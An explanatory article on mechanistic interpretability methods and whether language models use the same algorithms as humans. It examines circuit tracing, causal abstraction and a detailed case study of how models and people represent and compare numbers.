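# Do language models think with human algorithms? What circuit studies show

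## How language models and human minds are studied from the inside

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure those numbers carry out. Psychologists and neuroscientists have an older version of the same problem, since people add numbers, find rhymes and follow long sentences without noticing most of the steps.

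When a model and a person give the same answer, they may have used different algorithms, where an algorithm is the representations a system uses and the ordered steps by which it turns input into output. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a cash register, which could add in decimal, binary or Roman numerals and display the same total. Finding out which it uses requires looking inside or devising an indirect test.

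### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. At the start, the stream at "Dallas" holds little more than the identity of that token. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

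h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream at all positions. Each layer only adds to the stream, so its value at any depth is the starting value plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

The attention step consists of many attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it could draw on, and the match between them sets how much it copies from each place:

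weight = softmax(query · key / √d)

The softmax function turns the matches into positive shares that sum to one, and d is the length of the two vectors. A head at the final word, "is", can use these shares to fetch whatever the stream at "Dallas" holds at that layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a bank of neurons that transforms the information at a single position, and these banks seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. "Austin" scores highest, so the model adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

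Texas does not appear in this account. The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have learned from its training text that sentences like this end in "Austin".

### Reading and altering a model's activity

The most basic way to look for Texas is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity out of a model's internal activity. Researchers would record the residual stream on many sentences, some about places in Texas and some not, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the stream contains the information. But Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use it, since the stream also carries leftovers from earlier processing. A powerful probe can even learn to compute the property from unrelated clues. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on random labels and check how much better it does on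 the real ones.

Finding out what the model uses requires interference. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the model's activity with activity from another input. One could run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", save the activity at one layer, and paste it into the Dallas run. If the answer moves from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the pasted activity carried what mattered. A common score is

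recovery = (patched − Dallas) / (Oakland − Dallas)

where each term is the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Austin" in that run. A value near 1 means that the patch reproduced the whole difference, a value near 0 that it did almost nothing. The result holds for the chosen layer, position and pair of sentences, and a patch to a whole layer moves many things at once.

Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. For instance, researchers might remove one attention head and check whether the model still names the right capital. A clear failure is more informative than a correct answer, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and other components can compensate for the missing one. This redundancy also limits claims about circuits, the connected sets of components that together carry out a task. By the survey's estimate,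 a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour being studied.

In steering, researchers add or strengthen a chosen pattern while the model is running. For example, they might add a "Texas" pattern while the model writes a story about cooking and see whether the story moves to Texas. If it does, the pattern can influence the output, but the model may also represent Texas in other ways and rely on those in ordinary use.

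### Features and attribution graphs

All of these methods need a unit to read or alter. Single neurons work poorly because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLP layers. It builds their output from features, which are patterns that each ideally respond to one recognisable property. A penalty during training keeps only about a hundred features active at each token. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

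Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" made of more readable parts. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others in producing one output. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Even a short sentence can yield millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes about nine in ten of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

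*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes such a graph for the Dallas sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming some capital city. Both routes lead to features that promote the output "Austin".

The graph was still only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made it continue with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas sentence and switched on the "California" features from the Oakland sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento".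 Similar swaps also worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap would not have had this effect if the model had only memorised a phrase, so the evidence for a real Texas step is good. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which form a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

Attribution graphs also have weaknesses, most of which come from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that its top prediction matched the original model's about 50% of the time. They measured this on a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, using prompts that the small model got right without being very confident. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's numbers match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms, and the two models could still produce the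 same numbers by different mechanisms. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph for the Dallas sentence shows what information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more specific worry, using a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which hid the intermediate steps, and common training penalties favored this. This kind of error casts little doubt on the Texas finding, which the swap also supports, but it makes the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin less certain. A graph with no intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the model took none.

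Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs, which show that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context. The cases don't show how common the mechanism is.

### Which models researchers have opened up

Most circuit studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku or small open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public tools that draw attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which have about two and four billion adjustable numbers. All these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. This difference is especially important for studying internal mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much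 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A mechanism in Haiku is evidence of what a transformer can learn, but stronger models may use a different one.

Newer tools have been applied to stronger models, though they give less detail about the path from input to output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies one such tool, the Jacobian lens, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. For each layer, the lens calculates how a small change in the residual stream would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then ranks the words that the layer's current activity makes the model likely to produce at some point. These lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method can only name concepts that fit into a single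 token.

The lens allows the same kind of test as the Dallas swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through the layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency, so all four questions drew on one representation. Removing the whole set of such patterns left the model fluent but brought its multi-step reasoning close to zero.

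Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of how the human brain makes a small part of its contents available for report and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the findings with the human case and see several close similarities. Gurnee and colleagues note that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token.

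Another recent tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the activity and another to rebuild it from the description alone. The rebuilt activity captures 60–80% of the variation in the original. They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but invent details, such as a named king where the text mentions only a dynasty. The researchers also edited descriptions and steered Opus 4.6 using the difference between the activity rebuilt from the edited description and from the original one. The output changed as intended about half the time.

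### Inferring hidden steps in people

Psychologists cannot insert a concept such as California directly into a person's mind, so they infer hidden processes from patterns of errors, delays or relative difficulty, known as behavioural signatures.

Response times are the classic example. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits and then judge whether a test digit had been among them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, and the increase was the same for "yes" as for "no". Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with each item in turn and go through the whole list even after a match. Others later showed that a process which compares all the items at once, but more slowly as their number grows, can produce the same linear increase. The response times therefore rule out many algorithms but are consistent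 with more than one.

Errors also provide evidence about how people think. People who read a row of letters and write them down from memory tend to confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V, although they have only seen them. They seem to store the letters as sounds. Interference from a second task supports this explanation. If people must repeat "the, the, the" aloud while they read, the confusion between similar sounds largely disappears, presumably because their speech system is too busy to convert print into sound. In priming, one stimulus makes the next easier to process. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster just after reading "doctor", which suggests that the first word has already partly activated the second. People can also describe how they solved a problem, but researchers disagree about the value of these reports.

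Brain recordings come closer to the mechanism. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image combines the activity of a great many neurons. Electrodes on the scalp track activity by the millisecond but locate it only roughly. Single-cell recording in humans is possible mainly in patients who have electrodes implanted before epilepsy surgery. Doctors place these electrodes according to medical need, and they record only a tiny sample of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Neuroscientists also train decoders on brain recordings, but like probes, decoders can pick up information that the brain may not use. Brain injury and magnetic stimulation provide causal evidence and are a rough counterpart to ablation, but they affect whole patches of tissue.

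Researchers with access to a language model can read every number in it, change any of them and rerun the same sentence as often as they like, but they mostly have to infer what happens in a human mind. Still, researchers can have full access to a model without understanding it. He and colleagues note that biologists mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

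Model researchers, in turn, lack a direct equivalent of reaction time, psychology's most useful timing measure. A standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it takes as long to produce the first word of its answer to an easy question as to a hard one of the same length. To compare difficulty, researchers have to use error rates, the layer at which an intermediate result appears, or the amount of reasoning the model writes out.

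## What it means for two systems to use the same algorithm

In a 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to both minds and machines. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps.

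The cash register mentioned earlier solves the problem of addition. According to He and colleagues, if it holds numbers in decimal, its algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry to the next column when needed. Gears or a silicon chip could run this algorithm. Whether models and people share an algorithm is a question about this middle level, between the problem and the materials, so neither equal test scores nor a difference in materials can settle it.

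### Three machines that add

Imagine three sealed machines that add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and always get the right answer. To add 27 and 15, the first machine adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, and carries the 1, which it adds to the tens digits, 2 and 1, to get 4. The second looks up 27 and 15 in a table of all 10,000 possible pairs. The third starts at 27 and counts up by one, fifteen times.

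All three machines give 42 and agree on every other pair, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their answers alone. The observer would need other evidence, such as how long the machines take, what happens when they malfunction, or how they handle larger numbers.

| | Carrying | Table | Counting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Longer when there is a carry | The same for every pair | Grows with the second number |
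| Typical error on 27 + 15 | 32, from a lost carry | Any number, from a wrong entry | 41 or 43, from a miscount |
| 127 + 15 | Needs one more column | Has no entry | Works as before |
| Between question and answer | Column sums and a carry | Nothing | A running total |

These clues can mislead, because an engineer could build delays into the table machine to make it seem to count. Opening the machines gives better evidence, especially if the observer can change what is inside. Setting the carry to 0 in the first machine turns 42 into 32. In the counting machine, the running total is 30 after three steps, and changing it to 50 then produces 62. Overwriting one entry in the table changes the answer for that pair but not for 27 + 16. The circuits that language models use for addition are less tidy than any of these machines, but researchers study them in the same way.

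### Different materials and different levels of detail

A computer chip and a person with a pencil can both add by carrying digits. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state or carry out the same process. They have used it to argue that a mental state such as pain cannot simply be one type of brain activity. It also means the physical differences between a brain and a transformer do not rule out a shared algorithm, though they give no reason to expect one.

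A harder problem is deciding how much detail a description should include, which is called the grain problem. "Takes two numbers and returns their sum" describes all three machines, so they match at that level of detail. In a more detailed description, even two machines that carry can differ. One might finish the units column before starting on the tens, while the other adds both columns at once and corrects the tens afterwards. If the description is detailed enough, no two separately designed machines use the same algorithm.

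Computer scientists have also asked when two programs use the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme views, that every program is its own algorithm and that all programs computing the same function are the same algorithm, and treats any choice between them as partly subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) gives examples on which competent experts could disagree. One is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Modern versions divide and keep the remainder, which replaces many subtractions with one step, and people still call them Euclid's algorithm.

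Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove formally that if two models give the same outputs on a task, and researchers may describe them at any level of detail, the models always have matching descriptions. Each model can be described as a single step from input to output, so "same algorithm" would mean only that the models give the same answers.

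Researchers therefore have to choose a level of detail before comparing two systems. A sensible choice for comparing models with people is the level at which psychological theories disagree. For addition, that level would include whether the system uses a carry but not which neurons hold the carry.

### Three checks

Once the level of detail is fixed, three checks help determine whether two systems use the same algorithm. The systems should compute the same intermediate quantities, use them in the same causal roles, and show the same characteristic patterns of behaviour.

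A probe can help with the first check. It can show that a model's activity contains a carry, for example, but not that the model uses it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that researchers also have to choose which properties to probe for, so they may look for the ones that matter in human thought and miss those the model relies on.

The second check requires intervention, and the theory of causal abstraction gives it an exact form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. The central condition is

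τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the system, such as a neural network, and H is the algorithm. The letter i stands for a change to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the state of the network into the terms of the algorithm. The equation holds when changing the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. For example, a researcher could run a network on 23 + 14, which has no carry, and patch in the carry from 27 + 15. If the network implements the carrying algorithm, the answer should change from 37 to 47.

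Geiger and colleagues discuss a case in which this worked. The task is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Psychologists had suggested that a solver judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. A small network trained on the task contained both judgements, and swapping them had the predicted effects. But no set of neurons corresponded to either judgement. The researchers found them only after rotating the space of neural activity so that each new axis combined several neurons.

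A rotation is a modest translation, but if researchers allow any translation at all, the check becomes worthless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some translation will match any network to any algorithm. The paper also tests untrained language models with random connection strengths. These models could not complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, yet with a flexible enough translation they matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the interventions.

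Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. The restriction has some support, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. But it still assumes something about how networks store information, and some small networks don't fit that assumption.

Ablation can mislead in a simpler way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Switching off 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random ones did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed but that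 carried no detectable information about any particular city, so the ablation result did not show that they were a circuit for capitals.

For the third check, researchers compare errors and relative difficulty. Such patterns can fit more than one algorithm, as Sternberg's response times did. The comparison also depends on an assumption about which measurement of the model corresponds to which measurement of people, which *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls a linking hypothesis. Many studies, for example, assume that people read a word more slowly the lower the probability a model assigns to it. A close fit under one assumption may disappear under another, and larger models do not always predict reading times better. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing the contrasts on which theories disagree. For addition, testing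 whether sums with a carry are harder than similar sums without one would be more useful than finding that a model and a group of students both score 90%.

If a model passes all three checks, researchers can claim that it and people use the same algorithm at the stated grain, but only for the kinds of problem they tested. The claim would not cover how either learned the procedure. It would also be only as strong as the evidence about people, on whom researchers can rarely run the second check directly. A model could fail a check even though it uses the same steps as people. A transformer, for instance, would not show the human pattern of delays, because its timing does not vary with difficulty.

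### When several explanations fit one network

The checks would be more decisive if only one explanation could pass them. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, and the researchers found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logical operations in about 536 ways. The researchers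 also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had placements that passed every intervention, 159 in total.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of explanations in the circuit search rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. This may be encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show that it does.

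*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found related problems in GPT-2, a small, early language model, using the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the combined total. Each circuit favored the correct name every time when run alone. However, removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the rate for guessing between two names, even though most of the other circuit remained. The two circuits are therefore probably not independent backups.

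Yavuz found smaller-scale redundancy in two-step questions like the Dallas question. One goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models answer "Simba" instead. In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 were enough. Across three small models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of those, each of two non-overlapping subsets could also change it on its own.

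Some of these results weaken claims of sameness more than others. If two circuits in one model both carry digits, they are two realizations of one algorithm. The findings of Chen and colleagues and of Yavuz mostly concern where circuits are located, and they leave open whether the alternative circuits work by different steps. The XOR result is more serious because incompatible algorithms fitted the same network. Showing that a model's activity fits the human algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, until researchers have tested rival algorithms in the same way and found that they don't fit.

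Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control a model. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer, but it does not help much in a comparison with human thought, where the question is which of several algorithms a system uses.

Sun and Toneva try to compare models without first naming their algorithms. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. They test whether a model's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other model. If it does not, the two models probably work in the same way and score close to 1.

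The researchers tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two based on counting or comparing its elements, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 among different sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting group and the others, so the method also detected partial similarity. On the name-completion task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other and models from another family, Pythia, scored 0.92, but the score across the two families was only 0.13, in line with earlier circuit studies. Nobody can apply the method to people in this form because it requires a full record of internal activity and many altered copies of each system.

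### Marr's levels in learned systems

Cognitive scientists have begun to apply Marr's levels to language models directly. At the computational level, Ku and colleagues reason that because training rewards a model for predicting text, it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. GPT-4, a model from 2023, behaved as predicted. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. Someone who saw only these errors might have looked for an explanation in the model's counting procedure.

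At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology, such as collecting similarity judgements or looking for systematic mistakes. At the implementation level, they use patching and other ways of studying a model's components.

Davies and Khakzar point out that earlier researchers had mostly applied the levels to training, where the algorithm is the learning rule. For a trained model, the levels are uninformative until someone interprets its activity, because until then its representations are just lists of numbers and its algorithm is the entire calculation. Davies and Khakzar separate finding what a model represents, such as Texas in the Dallas example, from finding the operations it performs on those representations.

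Ku and colleagues list circuits under implementation, while Davies and Khakzar treat discovering circuits as the study of algorithms. This difference reflects a deeper objection, which Ku and colleagues also mention, that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. An engineer designing a cash register can choose an algorithm first and then choose parts to carry it out. Training instead adjusts a network's connections directly, and the result may follow a tidy procedure only approximately. Some researchers who use neural networks to model the mind even doubt that many aspects of human behaviour can be explained by their function.

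One reply is that the levels can be useful without being independent. According to He and colleagues, they constrain one another, and each still explains something the others leave out. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it is implausible that a model with 30 layers counts up 90 steps one at a time before producing a token. This fact about implementation helps narrow down the algorithm. The algorithmic description is still worth having if it correctly predicts what happens when researchers intervene.

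Approximate matches are harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would fit the network perfectly, but they suggest that the simpler one may explain more, partly because it lets us call the exception a mistake. Similarly, we say that a student who sometimes forgets to carry is still using the carrying method.

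## A sense of how large a number is

Most adults can tell that 812 is far larger than 97 without calculating. Psychologists call this rough sense of quantity approximate magnitude. To work out that 812 − 97 is 715, people need exact symbolic number, which combines digits or number words with learned rules. Many psychologists attribute the rough sense to an approximate number system, which also lets people judge which of two crowds is larger without counting. Infants and many animals can make similar judgements, so the system does not depend on language or schooling.

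The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the triple-code model, in which the brain represents numbers as digits, as words and as analogue magnitudes, and each code relies on different brain areas. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes the magnitude code as the central one for estimating and comparing numbers.

Brain studies only partly support the separation between exact and approximate number. In *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* (Yue, Guan and Wu, 2025), 29 adults solved addition and subtraction problems either exactly or approximately. Exact answers took longer and involved more activity in part of the left frontal lobe, while the size of the numbers affected right-hemisphere activity only in the approximate task. But some earlier studies found no clear neural separation between the two.

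### How people compare numbers

In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they chose the larger of two digits. People were faster when the digits were further apart (the distance effect), so 1 and 9 took less time than 1 and 2. People are also faster with small numbers than with large ones the same distance apart (the size effect), for example with 1 and 2 rather than 8 and 9. Both effects make sense if difficulty depends on the ratio between the numbers, but single digits are a poor test of this because distance and ratio change together. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.84 between distance and the smaller-to-larger ratio across all pairs from 1 to 9.

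The dependence on ratio is an example of Weber's law, which also holds for weight, brightness and other sensory quantities:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is a quantity, ΔS is the smallest difference a person can reliably notice, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120.

A common explanation is that people place numbers on a compressed mental number line, where the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms:

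distance(a, b) = |ln a − ln b|

On this scale, 1 and 2 are about 0.69 apart, 8 and 9 about 0.12, and 91 and 92 only about 0.01. The distance from 91 to 182 is the same as from 1 to 2. Young children and people with little formal schooling also tend to space small numbers too far apart when they place numbers on a line. Schooling makes the spacing more even.

Weber's law does not prove that the line is logarithmic. People might space numbers evenly but represent them with an error that grows in proportion to the number. Psychologists call this scalar variability, and it predicts the same dependence on ratio.

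Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence. Some neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys and other primates respond most strongly to a preferred number and less to nearby numbers. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024) describes the response curves as roughly bell-shaped and wider for larger numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the widths are about equal.

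### Looking for a compressed number line in models

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for the same compression in six open models. They used numbers close to powers of ten and recorded the activity at the "=" sign in prompts such as "a=a, b=b, x=". They reduced each recording to a position on a line and measured how the steps between successive powers of ten changed. A scaling index of 1 means the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, as on a logarithmic scale. An index below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithmic scale, and equally spaced numbers would give an index of 10.

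The result depended heavily on the method used to choose the line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activity varies most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses those values to find a direction that predicts them.

| Model | Order preserved (PCA; 1 = perfectly) | Scaling index, PCA | Scaling index, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
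| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

Mistral's numbers look almost perfectly logarithmic by one method and roughly evenly spaced by the other, although the second estimate is very uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are barely in order along the PCA line. The researchers also tested random strings of letters, ordered by length. These explained less of the variation in activity than numbers did, but in Pythia and Mistral they also formed an ordered, compressed line. Some of the compression may therefore come from the length of the text rather than the size of the number.

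*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences and measured the distance between every pair in the activity of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. This avoided having to choose a single line. In Llama's best layers, a logarithmic scale accounted for 83–88% of the variation in these distances and an even scale for 14–32%. The even scale was not the better fit in any of the 16 later layers of either model, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern more weakly. The number of digits explained much less than magnitude did. This is stronger evidence for compression, though Cacioli notes that other smoothly compressed scales would give similar results.

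Hu and colleagues studied only the numbers 1 to 9, but in a wider range of contexts, including counting, comparison and arithmetic. They used the similarity between two numbers' internal representations, rather than the models' answers, as a stand-in for human response time. On this measure BERT, an early language model, showed distance, size and ratio effects. Qwen2.5-Math showed clear distance and ratio effects, but its size effect varied with the task. The layout of the nine numbers' representations stayed almost the same from one task to another, even though most tasks used different parts of the model's activity.

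Individual neurons in language models can also be tuned to number, but the shapes of the response curves researchers find depend on how they select the neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found number-tuned neurons in all 17 models they tested on the numbers 1 to 40. When they selected neurons by correlation with number, they found only ones whose activity rose or fell steadily. This was almost inevitable, because a neuron that peaks at 20 has little overall correlation with number. When they used a selection method that also allowed for peaks, they found neurons with bell-shaped curves in every model, although these were rare among the best-tuned neurons in the Qwen models.

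Under the triple-code model, digits and number words should lead to a common sense of magnitude. In BERT, Hu and colleagues found that digits and words occupied separate regions with a similar internal layout. Wu and colleagues studied neurons with bell-shaped response curves, comparing each neuron's responses to forms such as "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two curves had an average correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. These models seem to represent magnitude in a partly shared way across digits and words.

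### Whether models use magnitude to compare numbers

A transformer's response times cannot show a distance effect, so an early test by Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to the correct answer. Direct questions about numbers were too easy, so they assigned the numbers to x and y and asked which was larger. GPT-3 gave the correct answer a higher probability when the numbers were further apart, and the same happened with the sizes of animals. The effect was absent for the order of letters in the alphabet and reversed for months, although people usually show a distance effect for letters too.

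Errors can show a similar pattern. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model compared three-digit numbers after 8,192 examples. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth.

Cacioli made comparison harder by mixing formats, as in "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater than the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, and Qwen's was 0.18. Both estimates are very imprecise, so they are only weak evidence of a match. Mistral had the same logarithmic geometry, but the absolute difference between quantities predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did. It also scored no better than chance when comparing plain digits.

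Mistral's failure suggests that a model can represent magnitude without using it properly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found the same problem in seven small models, using questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A probe could read the correct comparison from the models' activity more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Two of them nearly always chose the second number. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

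To test whether the models use the logarithm of a number, Cacioli changed their activity along a direction that predicted it. In an early layer of Llama, this affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as changes in random directions, although the average shift in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the change had little more effect than a random one. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral. The test has a serious weakness, because Cacioli chose the direction using only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many directions would fit those numbers perfectly, and the model may use a different one from the one Cacioli chose.

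Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* by searching for a direction that changed the answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. In one example, the numbers were 12 and 61. The researchers replaced the activity for 12 along a single direction with the activity from a run in which the first number was 99, and the model answered "12". The swap seems to have changed the model's representation of the first number's size but not of its digits. Such swaps worked in 94% of cases for the first number and 79% for the second.

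Hindupur and colleagues also traced how Qwen compares two numbers. An attention head copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second, where the model keeps the two magnitudes along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in one MLP layer then compare them within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results to signal which number is larger. In the usual account of human comparison, both magnitudes lie on the same line, each with an uncertain position, and people make mistakes when those positions overlap. Qwen therefore uses the same kind of quantity as people but seems to compare it differently.

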